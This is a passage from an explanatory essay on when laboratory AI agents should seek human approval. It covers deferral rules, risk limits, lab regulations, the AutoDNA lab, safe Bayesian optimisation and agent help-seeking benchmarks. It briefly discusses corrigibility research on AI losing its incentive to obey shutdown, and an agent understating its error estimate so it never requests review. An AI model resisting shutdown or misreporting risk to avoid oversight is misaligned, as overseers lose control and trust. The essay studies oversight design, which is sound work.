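If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So always deferring to her is not the best policy, even though she reasons perfectly. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often under the best policy, even though these seem like obvious ways to make it defer more.

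But if the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. A laboratory can't send its chemist everything, but it can often send the most important reading, which will improve her decisions more than asking her more often.

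The system may also be wrong about its own uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in how a system represents human goals can remove the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. It suggests considering designs that need weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. The deferral rule has the same weakness if the agent supplies the numbers. Suppose the agent estimates p_m for a hotter run as 1 in 10,000 when the true figure is 1 in 500. A review then appears to prevent only $16 of harm, so the agent never requests one. The laboratory should calculate the rule from its own trials and give the agent the resulting limits.

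Some critics argue that a capable system shouldn't be so obedient. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Milli and colleagues in which an agent that infers what an imperfectly rational person wants can do better than one that follows her literal instructions. This may be true on average, but a laboratory also needs to predict what its equipment will do, and an agent that stops when told to is easier to predict than one that stops when it agrees. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between them. In the invented reactor, an order to stop heating should always take effect, but an order to cut all power could stop the stirrer and the coolant.

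The numbers in this calculation are guesses, but rough guesses are often good enough. Approving each of the 12 runs separately is worthwhile only if p_m is above 1 in 1,280, while approving the envelope is worthwhile as long as p_m is above 1 in 22,400. If the chemist thinks p_m is somewhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 5,000, she can't be sure that separate approvals are worthwhile, but she should approve the envelope.

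### Where expected value fails

The calculation is reasonable for damage to equipment, which the laboratory owns and can replace, but much less reasonable for injuries. Suppose a run is worth $20,000 instead of $2,000. Refusing 2% of good runs then costs $400 a run, more than the $320 of harm the review prevents, so under the rule the laboratory would skip the review. That may be a sensible trade if only the laboratory's own glassware is at risk. But if a technician would lose his hand in the accident, the laboratory would be removing his protection because its results had become more valuable to somebody else.

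Weighting the injury more heavily doesn't entirely solve this, because a large enough V can still outweigh it. The person making the decision may also have no settled way to compare the two. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to people who can't rank some outcomes, perhaps because they have several aims.

Expected cost is harder to use for very rare catastrophes. A 1 in 10 million chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $1,000 a run. If the true chance is ten times higher or lower, the expected cost is $10,000 or $100, and no laboratory could tell from its own records which figure is right. The risk also has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000 on every run, but a laboratory could budget for that loss, whereas it and its neighbours might not survive the disaster.

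Even ordinary probabilities can be too uncertain for Chow's rule, which assumes that they are exact. For this reason, Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule isn't appropriate when a program estimates its confidence from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. This is another reason for a laboratory to set thresholds separately for each row of the authority table.

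Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between abstaining because a case is ambiguous and abstaining because it is unlike anything in the training data. In an ambiguous case, the system may estimate fairly well how likely it is to be wrong. In an unfamiliar one, its estimate of that probability, p_m, may be worthless, and putting it into a formula only makes it look more reliable. A laboratory should therefore send very unfamiliar conditions to a person without doing the calculation.

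When the two kinds of cost are in different units, a limit can replace the price. Franc and colleagues analyse a classifier that answers as many cases as it can while keeping the average risk of its answers below a target. They prove that the best strategy has the same form as Chow's, with a threshold on the risk of each case. But the average can meet the target even when one run is dangerous. Suppose that the target is 1 in 5,000, eight runs each have a risk of 1 in 20,000, and a ninth has a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 6,400, so all nine may go ahead, including the one whose risk is five times the target. Where people could be hurt, separate limits on the risk of each run and on each person's total exposure are safer.

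### Limits on tolerable risk

Safety regulators usually set a maximum risk of injury before anyone compares costs and benefits. In Britain this practice grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 inquiry report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, sets out a framework for hazards in general. In 2025 HSE said that it was moving the framework to its website and did not intend to change the principles.

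The framework divides risks into three regions. HSE normally treats a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and a risk in the bottom region as broadly acceptable. People may tolerate a risk in the middle region for the sake of its benefits, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE gives these guidelines for an individual's risk of death.

| Boundary | Risk of death per year |
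|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for members of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE sets the upper limit because comparing costs with benefits does not cap risk, and society regards some risks as too likely or too extreme to accept. It has a separate guideline for major industrial sites, where it regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of it is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

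Applying the limit to the invented reactor gives a different answer from the earlier calculation. Suppose the 1 in 500 risk applied to each of the 3,000 runs in a year, not just to those on one unusual night. The laboratory would expect six accidents a year. If one accident in 1,000 killed the technician, his risk of death would be 6 in 1,000 a year. The approved envelope would reduce this to 1.8 in 1,000, and approving every run separately would reduce it to 1.2 in 1,000. His risk would still be above the limit with either review, even though both save money.

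The laboratory therefore can't rely on review alone. Suppose it adds an interlock that independently stops 99% of the remaining accidents. With the envelope, the technician's risk falls to about 1 in 56,000 a year, which is in the middle region. The laboratory must then consider whether further precautions are reasonably practicable. HSE cites a Court of Appeal case about a mine, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it. HSE's framework deliberately tilts this balance towards safety by requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A review that costs slightly more than the injury it prevents might fail the deferral rule but still be required.

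The upper limits are a weak standard for most laboratories. HSE derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and says that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate was about 1 in 21,000 a year in British construction and about 1 in 389,000 in the service sector. The technician also faces risks from other equipment, so the reactor should account for only part of his limit. A laboratory might reasonably allow the reactor a tenth of the construction rate, or about 1 in 210,000 a year. The reactor with its interlock would not meet that standard, even though preventing each remaining accident might cost more than paying for it.

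## Deciding which approvals a person must always give

A limit on risk lets an agent act whenever the estimated risk is low enough. For a few decisions, a laboratory should require a person's approval even then, because the reason for requiring it doesn't depend on the estimate.

A person must always approve an experiment if a regulation requires an official's approval, however accurate the agent is. The risk of misuse is a less obvious reason to require a person's approval. The deferral rule accounts for harm from decisions that turn out badly, but someone who wants to hurt people with an experiment does so when it succeeds. A laboratory can't estimate that danger from its own trials, and more reliable equipment may increase it.

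A laboratory cannot recover a gas or an organism that has left the building. If the organism reproduces, the amount released doesn't limit the harm, and the laboratory learns that its estimate was wrong only when it is too late to act.

An experiment may also expose people who never agreed to it, such as the neighbours of the invented reactor, whereas the technician there had accepted the waste from a reaction that someone had explained to him. Even if the agent calculates the neighbours' risk correctly, it still doesn't have their permission. A person has to ask those she can reach and take responsibility for deciding on behalf of the rest.

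Someone must also answer for the outcome by explaining the decision, repairing what they can, and facing consequences if they were careless. An agent can produce an explanation, but it faces no consequences.

All of this concerns permission to go ahead. Automatic safety actions still don't wait for a signature, and a signature doesn't override an interlock.

### What the OSHA standard requires

Some rules require a human decision, while others require a safe outcome and let the laboratory choose how to achieve it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard for hazardous chemicals in laboratories, 29 CFR 1910.1450, contains both kinds of requirement. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), an employer must keep workers' exposure below set limits and write a Chemical Hygiene Plan stating when an operation needs prior approval from the employer or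 the employer's "designee". The standard is still in force, and OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* lists its last amendment as March 2012.

The employer chooses which operations go on the list. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, gives work with a potentially explosive chemical as an example. The standard doesn't define "designee", but it dates from 1990, when the word surely meant a person. The plan must also name the staff responsible for carrying it out, including a chemical hygiene officer, who must be an employee with suitable training or experience. An employer who designated an AI agent to give approvals would be relying on a doubtful reading of the rule.

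The standard has gaps that matter for an automated reactor. It defines a hazardous chemical as one that endangers health or displaces breathable air, and it lists explosive and self-reactive chemicals separately, as physical hazards. The main danger in the invented reactor is runaway heat, so the approval clause might not cover it unless the ingredients are also harmful to health. The standard exempts uses with no potential for employee exposure, giving test strips and pregnancy kits as examples. Running the reactor in an empty building wouldn't qualify, because the technician still fills the bottles and removes the waste. The standard also protects only employees, and federal OSHA has no authority over state universities in states such as Texas.

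An appendix, OSHA's *National Research Council Recommendations Concerning Chemical Hygiene in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory)*, goes further but is not binding. It recommends that supervisors review procedures for safety problems before assigning them to others, that scaling up a reaction get additional review, and that the chemical hygiene officer approve purchases of high-risk chemicals. A laboratory could apply all three recommendations to an agent. Giving an agent a campaign is much like assigning a procedure to a junior colleague, and an agent that can order supplies should not be able to order dangerous ones.

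### Unattended experiments and dangerous biology

Universities add their own rules for experiments that run with nobody present. These vary but commonly require permission from a supervisor or safety office, a door sign listing the contents and a telephone number, and equipment that fails safely if the power or cooling water stops. The permission has to come from a person, whereas the fail-safe requirement specifies how the equipment must behave. Such rules suit a researcher who knows beforehand what will happen overnight. If an agent will choose the conditions during the night, the permission should name the operating envelope. The chemist should also ask the safety office whether an experiment she watches by camera from home counts as attended.

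US oversight of dangerous biological research has been changing since 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that could make a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to replace a 2024 policy under which researchers identified projects of concern, their institutions reviewed them, and the funding agency decided. It missed the September 2025 deadline. A laboratory should get the current requirements in writing from its funder rather than leave the agent to work them out from old documents.

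Separate federal regulations for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins require registration and, for certain experiments, prior government approval. These regulations and the 2024 policy call for human decisions, and a good safety record doesn't exempt a project from those decisions. Policies that work through federal funding have less influence over private laboratories that receive no federal money.

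DNA and RNA are controlled differently. Companies that make them to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many do so voluntarily. A 2024 US framework was to make federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. The 2025 order called for a revised version within 90 days, but that deadline also passed without one. The main requirement of screening is that dangerous orders go unfilled. Software can compare the sequences, but a person usually has to judge a doubtful match or customer. If an agent places the order, the supplier still needs a real person to vet as the customer, so a named member of staff should countersign it. A laboratory that makes its own DNA has no supplier to screen its requests, so it needs to screen them itself.

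### The European rules

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a laboratory builds only for its own research may qualify. A general-purpose model on sale to everyone doesn't become exempt when a chemist uses it. Another exemption covers research on AI systems before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

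Falling outside the exemption may change little for a laboratory. The Act's strictest duties, which the EU is phasing in, apply to listed high-risk uses and to safety components of certain products. Choosing a reaction's temperature is not a listed use. Even for a high-risk system, the Act requires only that people can oversee, override and stop it, so a human on the loop would generally be enough, without anyone having to approve each action.

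The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires manufacturers to make safe machines, including machines whose behaviour changes as their software learns, which must stay within a defined task and space. A supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile robot from a distance. These requirements concern safe outcomes and means of intervening, so a fully compliant robot could still carry out an experiment that no person had approved. The regulation also excludes machinery specially built for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. It might therefore cover a commercial robot arm but not the home-made reactor beside it.

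A laboratory could probably comply with all these rules and still let its agent start an unfamiliar reaction in the middle of the night, so the laboratory itself has to decide most of the approvals to reserve for a person.

### AutoDNA and its 11,382 operations

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows how much can happen without a person's approval. Its AI agents plan and carry out experiments on DNA and RNA. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that *Nature* published the research on 4 November 2026. An earlier version, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains how the agents divide the work.

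A user types a request in ordinary language. A planning agent drafts procedures with help from a second agent that searches the scientific literature, and a third rules out procedures the laboratory lacks the supplies for. A programming agent turns the rest into instrument code. An execution agent schedules and runs the code and reports the results. The planning agent then decides whether to try again, drawing on a sixth agent that suggests improvements. The 2025 version doesn't describe any step where a person approves the experiment or anyone screens it for misuse.

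In the longest demonstration, the system wrote a one-sentence quotation into 78 short strands of DNA and read it back correctly. In the 2025 version, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 operations on 25 instruments, or about one operation a minute for almost a week. 中村 gives the published figure as 11,382 operations. If a person had spent 30 seconds approving each of those, the approvals would have taken 95 hours.

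Two smaller demonstrations show what an approval would have to cover. In one, the agents improved a method of making DNA, raising the average yield of each step from 93% to 98%. They chose which variables to change and added an ingredient that wasn't in the original procedure. Approval of a temperature range alone would not have covered these choices, so an approval also needs to list the permitted materials. In the other demonstration, three users were competing for equipment. When a heater was busy, the agents rewrote one procedure to use a different instrument. The change was harmless and saved time, but an approval given for one version of a procedure may not be valid for the next, so it should state which changes cancel it.

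Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The 2025 version mentions only replenishing reagents during the DNA storage run. Almost all of these tasks kept the experiment going, and none required anyone to ask whether it was a good idea.

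### What a simulation can't check

AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it on the instruments. Turner says this might catch, for example, an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. In the 2025 version, the agents corrected a similar mistake by checking the code against the instruments' documentation. The programming agent noticed that its code left out a transfer and would have heated and measured empty wells. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* also mentions that the system tracks the state of each instrument, which should help it avoid collisions between experiments.

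Many physical errors would pass such checks. If someone had swapped two tubes, correct code would still produce a wrong result. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, a 2026 preprint, lists sample mix-ups, contamination, gradual drift and silent failures among the reasons that biology in a real laboratory departs from the plan. Better sensors and simulations could reduce these errors.

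Even a better simulation would only check whether the equipment will carry out an experiment correctly, not what the experiment is for. A harmful experiment can pass this check as easily as a useful one, and correcting its code makes it more likely to work. The instrument code contains little of the information the laboratory needs to decide whether the experiment should happen at all: what the product could do, who wants it and why, and where it will go afterwards.

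Software can also help by comparing requests with known dangers before anything runs. But serious misuse is presumably rare, so most of the requests it flags may be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a screening program flags 95% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag about 200 harmless ones and probably the malicious one. Refusing them all would block a lot of good research, and approving them all would make the screening pointless, so a person has to review them, ask the users what they are doing, and be able to say no. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because people who intend harm try to hide it, which is another reason not to base the decision on a calculated probability alone.

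### The dispute over AutoDNA's oversight

The published paper started an argument about supervision, which Turner relays from *Nature*'s news report and an accompanying commentary. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, objected that after setting up the operation, a user is no longer involved and can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated plan for biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing deliberate misuse). He said the plan should include explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. In the commentary, James Zou argued that operational safety is not the same as biosecurity, and that a key safeguard is to screen proposed experiments before anyone conducts them.

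They disagree less than they seem to. Chen concedes that the laboratory would need most of what Lucks wants, but does not claim that it already has it. The main difference is that Lucks worries about what happens during an experiment, and Zou about what happens before it. Zou's safeguard matters more for misuse, because someone watching AutoDNA for a week would see pipettes and robot arms moving small volumes of liquid, and a harmful experiment might look exactly the same. Lucks's point is stronger for faults and for experiments that change direction, because an agent that rewrites its own procedure can move away from what the screener approved. A laboratory that screens the proposal should therefore screen it again if the materials or the purpose change.

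The demonstrations shouldn't cause too much alarm, because they involved only nucleic acids, without cells or animals. Turner also notes that the paper neither establishes that novices can perform dangerous biological work nor measures how much help they might get. He wants tests of the whole system, using agents that can act as well as write, to see whether screening detects prohibited experiments before they run. Without such tests, neither the critics nor the builders can say how large the danger is.

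Someone other than the person requesting an AutoDNA experiment should approve it. Wu and colleagues want AutoDNA to serve non-specialists, so the requester may not understand the experiment well enough to judge its risk, and already wants the result. Asking the requester "Do you want to proceed?" is therefore a particularly weak form of approval.

### When approval becomes a formality

Critics argue that mandatory approval becomes a formality, like the forms in large institutions that nobody reads. The approver signs everything, the work is delayed, and people assume that somebody checked. This can be worse than no approval, since they may then drop other precautions.

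The objection is right about long lists. At two minutes each, approving the invented reactor's 3,000 runs a year would take 100 hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end (approval fatigue). If the laboratory requires a person's approval only for new campaigns and changes of limits, there may be 20 requests a year, which would take 20 hours at an hour each. So the remedy is mostly to require approval for fewer decisions. The calculation in the previous section might justify requiring approval for every run, but that requirement doesn't belong on a list of things that no calculation can waive.

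A scientist quoted in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, compares laboratory robots to self-driving cars and says people should set the destinations but not always do the driving. This is a good guide to which approvals to reserve for a person, except that some ways of reaching a harmless goal affect other people. A search for a higher yield, for example, could produce waste that the technician never agreed to handle.

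An approver can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if she knew what she was approving, had the competence and time to judge it, and could have refused without being punished for the delay. Keeping the list of required approvals short doesn't guarantee these conditions. If her phone showed one line of text and her manager expected 12 runs by morning, blaming her after an accident would be unfair and wouldn't improve the next approval. Much of the responsibility would belong to the manager, who had made refusal impractical.

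A named individual should give the approval, because a group such as "the safety team" can't explain the reasoning behind it. The record should include the exact plan and limits the approver saw, her reason for accepting them, and any later changes. If the changes weren't recorded, a later reader of the campaign record that Liu and colleagues describe could easily assume that someone had approved the raised injection limit. The approver should also expect a colleague to review some of her decisions later, including those after which nothing went wrong. If she has to answer only for approvals that end in accidents, then which decisions she answers for is mostly a matter of luck.

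Scientific publishing already makes named people answerable for work done by robots. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that the disputed A-Lab paper later received a correction. Robots had made the powders, but the paper had named authors whom critics could question. However, a correction after the event does not help when an experiment causes an irreversible release.

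For the invented laboratory, the reserved approvals might look like this.

| Decision | Main reason to reserve it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Start a campaign with a new reaction or a new purpose | Law and possible misuse | The professor, and a reviewer from outside the group |
| Buy a high-risk chemical | Possible misuse | The chemical hygiene officer |
| Use more material than the written maximum | Law, if the Chemical Hygiene Plan lists it | The chemical hygiene officer |
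| Widen the operating envelope or change the authority table | Accountability | The chemist who answers for the campaign, and a colleague |
| Send anything to the drain or the outside air | Irreversible release | The building's safety office |
| Give the technician a new kind of waste | Exposure without consent | The chemist, once the technician has agreed |

The agent may prepare any of these requests, and its summary of the hazards may be better than a person's. But the agent shouldn't be able to approve them, choose who does, or split one request into smaller ones that each fall below a threshold. None of these decisions is urgent, so if the approver is ill or asleep, the request can wait for her or for a deputy the laboratory has named in advance. If neither responds, the request is refused.

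## Setting the signals that make a system stop and ask

A system can look up whether a decision is on the list of reserved approvals. It is harder to detect, during a run, that a reading can't be trusted or that the next step is unlike anything the laboratory has tried. Escalation signals are meant to catch these cases. A chemist can write some of them in an afternoon, while others are statistical rules that the laboratory has to fit to its own data. Escalation signals supplement the automatic responses to urgent faults, such as a loss of coolant.

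### Fixed signals

The simplest signal is a value outside the operating envelope. The system should stop and ask both when such a value is requested and when it is measured, since a mixture can overheat after an ordinary request. The Medicine Maker, a trade magazine, reports that a review of automated laboratories for biological production called for human checkpoints whenever measurements fall outside expected ranges.

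A system should also ask when its sensors disagree. Suppose the invented reactor has two thermometers in the vessel, each with a random error of 0.3 degrees (one standard deviation). The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42 degrees, and a reasonable threshold is three times that. Two healthy thermometers will still differ by more than the threshold in about 0.3% of readings. With one reading a second, that makes about ten false alarms an hour, so the system should ask only if the difference stays above the threshold for several readings in a row. A missing reading should count as a disagreement. Comparing the two thermometers won't reveal that both have slipped out of the liquid on the same clip, so it's better to compare different kinds of measurement, such as the temperature in the vessel and the heat that the jacket removes.

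A result can also be too far from its prediction. The usual measure is

z = (measured value − predicted value) / standard deviation of the prediction

If the yield model predicts 72% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a measured yield of 81% gives a z of 4.5, which should stop the agent from acting on that result. Slow drift is harder to catch because no single result looks odd. A running total can detect it. After each run, the agent adds z − 0.5 to the total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and asks the operator when it reaches 5. If every yield is one standard deviation above its prediction, the total reaches 5 after ten runs, within a single night.

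A system should limit how many times it retries a failed step. If a transfer fails by chance 5% of the time, it would fail three times in a row by chance only once in 8,000 attempts. After three failures, the cause is therefore probably a lasting fault, such as the foam at Genentech, which more retries won't fix. The system should count failures per vessel, not per command, because otherwise an agent could reset the count by rewording its request.

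The last fixed signal is a step that isn't in the protocol. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher quoted in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, recommends telling the AI: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a good rule, but an instruction works only if the agent follows it. A separate program can compare each request with a list of permitted steps.

All of these signals depend on what the instruments report. A pump that reports "done" after every command gives the program nothing to check, while a pump used with a balance can report how much weight the supply bottle lost. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* calls for this kind of machine-checkable evidence.

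### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Fixed signals work poorly for an agent searching for better conditions, because a good search has to try unfamiliar ones. Many such searches use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used the method to tune real hardware.

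*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constrained optimisation, in which only the final answer has to respect the limits, from safe optimisation, in which every setting tried along the way must respect them with high probability. A laboratory with a hazardous reaction needs safe optimisation, because constrained optimisation can try dangerous settings before it finds a good one.

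Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm for this, SafeOpt. It starts from at least one setting that people already know to be safe. Its model, a Gaussian process, gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every other setting, and these define the confidence bounds:

prediction ± b × standard deviation

The multiplier b sets how cautious the bounds are. The algorithm marks a new setting as safe if some setting already marked safe satisfies

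lower bound − L × distance to the new setting ≥ h

Here h is the lowest acceptable value and L is the fastest rate at which the measured quantity can change. From the settings marked safe, SafeOpt selects those that might be the best and those that might help it mark more settings as safe, then tries the one whose value is most uncertain.

In the invented reactor, the measured quantity could be the cooling margin, which is how many degrees a run's peak temperature stays below the danger point. The laboratory requires a margin of at least 5 degrees. At the reviewed temperature, the model predicts a margin of 12, with bounds of 10 and 14, and the chemist is sure that each extra degree of temperature reduces the margin by at most 1.25 degrees. The agent may therefore go up to 4 degrees hotter, since 10 − 1.25 × 4 = 5. If a run at that higher temperature raises the lower bound there to 7.5, the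 agent may go another 2 degrees hotter.

SafeOpt has no way to consult an operator, so it never tries a setting it can't mark as safe. A laboratory could choose to refuse some of those settings and send the rest to the chemist. After the run at 4 degrees, the model's predictions might look like this.

| Degrees above the reviewed run | Predicted margin | Confidence bounds | What the system does |
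|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 8 to 11 | Runs it |
| 7 | 7 | 4 to 10 | Asks the chemist |
| 14 | 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 | Refuses, because even the upper bound is below 5 |

The chemist can help most with settings that the algorithm cannot reach alone. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to unstable combustion, notes that the safe settings may form separate regions, and the algorithm may then stay in the one where it started. A chemist who knows of a second safe region can approve one run there, and the search can continue from that run.

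Stricker and colleagues give the person a larger role. Their software shows an expert a set of candidate experiments, each with its predicted result, its uncertainty and its probability of meeting the limits, and the expert picks some. In a simulated cell culture with eight adjustable variables, this approach beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the expert had perfect knowledge of the process, which real chemists don't have. They also cite a study in which expert knowledge helped early in a search, but the algorithm alone was more efficient later.

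### How far to trust the bounds

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt will never try an unsafe setting. The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, that the measurement noise is limited, and that the unknown function is as smooth as the user has claimed. It also requires the correct multiplier b, but the value given by theory is often so large that the algorithm can hardly explore. Programmers have therefore tended to use a fixed value such as 2 or 3.

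Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested how safe this shortcut is. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with b set to 2, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. None did when they calculated b correctly, but that calculation used the function's true smoothness, which a laboratory wouldn't know. They propose a version whose safety depends on L instead. This suits a chemist better, because she can reason about how fast a cooling margin could shrink but would find it hard to put a number on the abstract measure of smoothness in the original proof.

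In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) successfully used the method on two Swiss accelerators, with up to 16 settings and 224 constraints. Their program plots the predicted safe region during the search so that experts can inspect it and correct the model. In one of their artificial examples, the model assumes the function is smoother than it is and marks the wrong region as safe, and the program then tries an unsafe setting. The accelerators have separate protection that stops the beam, so such a mistake would usually cause a delay.

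Lee and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering*, compared several methods on a standard chemical reactor problem. They note that SafeOpt has to divide continuous settings into a grid, and that it can't handle several safety limits at once, although later variants can. Stricker and colleagues cite a report that safe Bayesian optimisation cut violations by about 80% when tuning isotope separation. A reactor would still need an interlock for the remaining violations.

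SafeOpt also expands the range of settings it tries in small steps. Evidence supports each step, but an error in the model affects all of them. The chemist should therefore set an outer limit that the algorithm can't extend, however safe the settings beyond it appear.

### Learning to defer

Confidence bounds measure how unsure the model is, but they don't show whether a person would do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this in 2018 in *Predict Responsibly*, which introduced "learning to defer". They train a program to answer some cases and pass on the others, and judge it by the combined performance of program and person. With a charge for asking, the objective is to minimise the sum over all cases of

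(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + cost of asking)

where s is 1 if the program defers and 0 if it answers. Chow's rule, with its single penalty, can't take account of which cases the person is good at.

Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treat "defer" as one more answer the model can learn to give. If every error is equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer when the person is more likely than the model to be right about that case. They designed a training objective that leads to this rule, given enough data.

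Suppose the hypothetical agent has a 60% chance of correctly explaining an odd temperature curve, and a chemist at home, looking at the same curve, has a 55% chance. The agent shouldn't ask her, even though it is very unsure. Now suppose the agent is 85% likely to be right about whether there is foam in the vessel, and a technician standing beside the vessel is 97% likely to be right. The agent should ask him, even though it is fairly confident.

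To learn such a rule, a program needs many cases that record the model's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. A trial with 200 proposals, of which six are unsafe, is much too small. The rule is also specific to the person who supplied the answers, so one learned from a chemist's afternoon work may not fit a colleague whom the system wakes at three in the morning. For now, the method is best suited to frequent, low-hazard decisions, such as whether to accept a sample reading.

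### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs far fewer cases, and it works with any model that scores its options. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) presented a well-known early use called KnowNo. In one example, a robot was told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. Its language model listed the possible actions and gave each a probability, and KnowNo kept every action whose probability was above a threshold. If only one action was left, the robot carried it out. Otherwise, it asked a person.

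The threshold comes from calibration cases in which people have already identified the right action. The score of each case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly. Suppose the laboratory has 199 such cases and accepts an error rate of 5%. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

(199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190

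If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 possible positions among the old scores. The chance that it is no larger than the 190th smallest old score is therefore at least 190/200, or 95%.

If the 190th score is 0.88, the system keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.12. Suppose the invented reactor warms slightly and the agent gives 0.70 to slowing the feed, 0.20 to closing it and 0.10 to carrying on. Slowing and closing the feed both pass the threshold, so the system asks the operator. If the agent had given 0.95 to slowing the feed, the system would have acted alone. It should also ask if no action passes the threshold.

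The method guarantees that the remaining actions include the right one at least 95% of the time, however bad the model is, because a worse model leaves more actions and the system asks the operator more often. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so if one step in twenty is hazardous, a system could be wrong on every hazardous step and still meet the target. The errors also add up over a night. If each of 12 runs includes one such decision, with an independent 5% chance of error, 46% of nights would contain at least one error.

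The guarantee also requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Unfamiliar experiments break this assumption. If all 199 cases come from the reviewed temperature range, they don't show how often the model is wrong at higher temperatures. There it might give 0.95 to the wrong action, leaving it as the only option, and the system would go ahead without asking. An agent that uses each result to choose its next experiment breaks the assumption by design, since it keeps moving away from the conditions in which the laboratory collected the calibration cases.

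Newer methods adjust the threshold as results arrive. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) compares one of them with SafeOpt on a simulated chemical reactor over 50 rounds. The new method met its safety target at every level of measurement noise, whereas SafeOpt met it only when the noise was large enough. But the target allowed a certain rate of violations, which was acceptable because a violation meant only that too much of the material had turned into unwanted products. It would not be acceptable if a violation could cause an explosion.

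### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

An AI agent could also decide for itself when it needs help, without a threshold. Recent tests suggest that agents are bad at this, though the tests used office and software tasks, not laboratory work.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested models on 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five pieces of necessary information removed or made unclear. For example, an agent might have to count "quick pit stops" without being told what counts as quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing or unclear information. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

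| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

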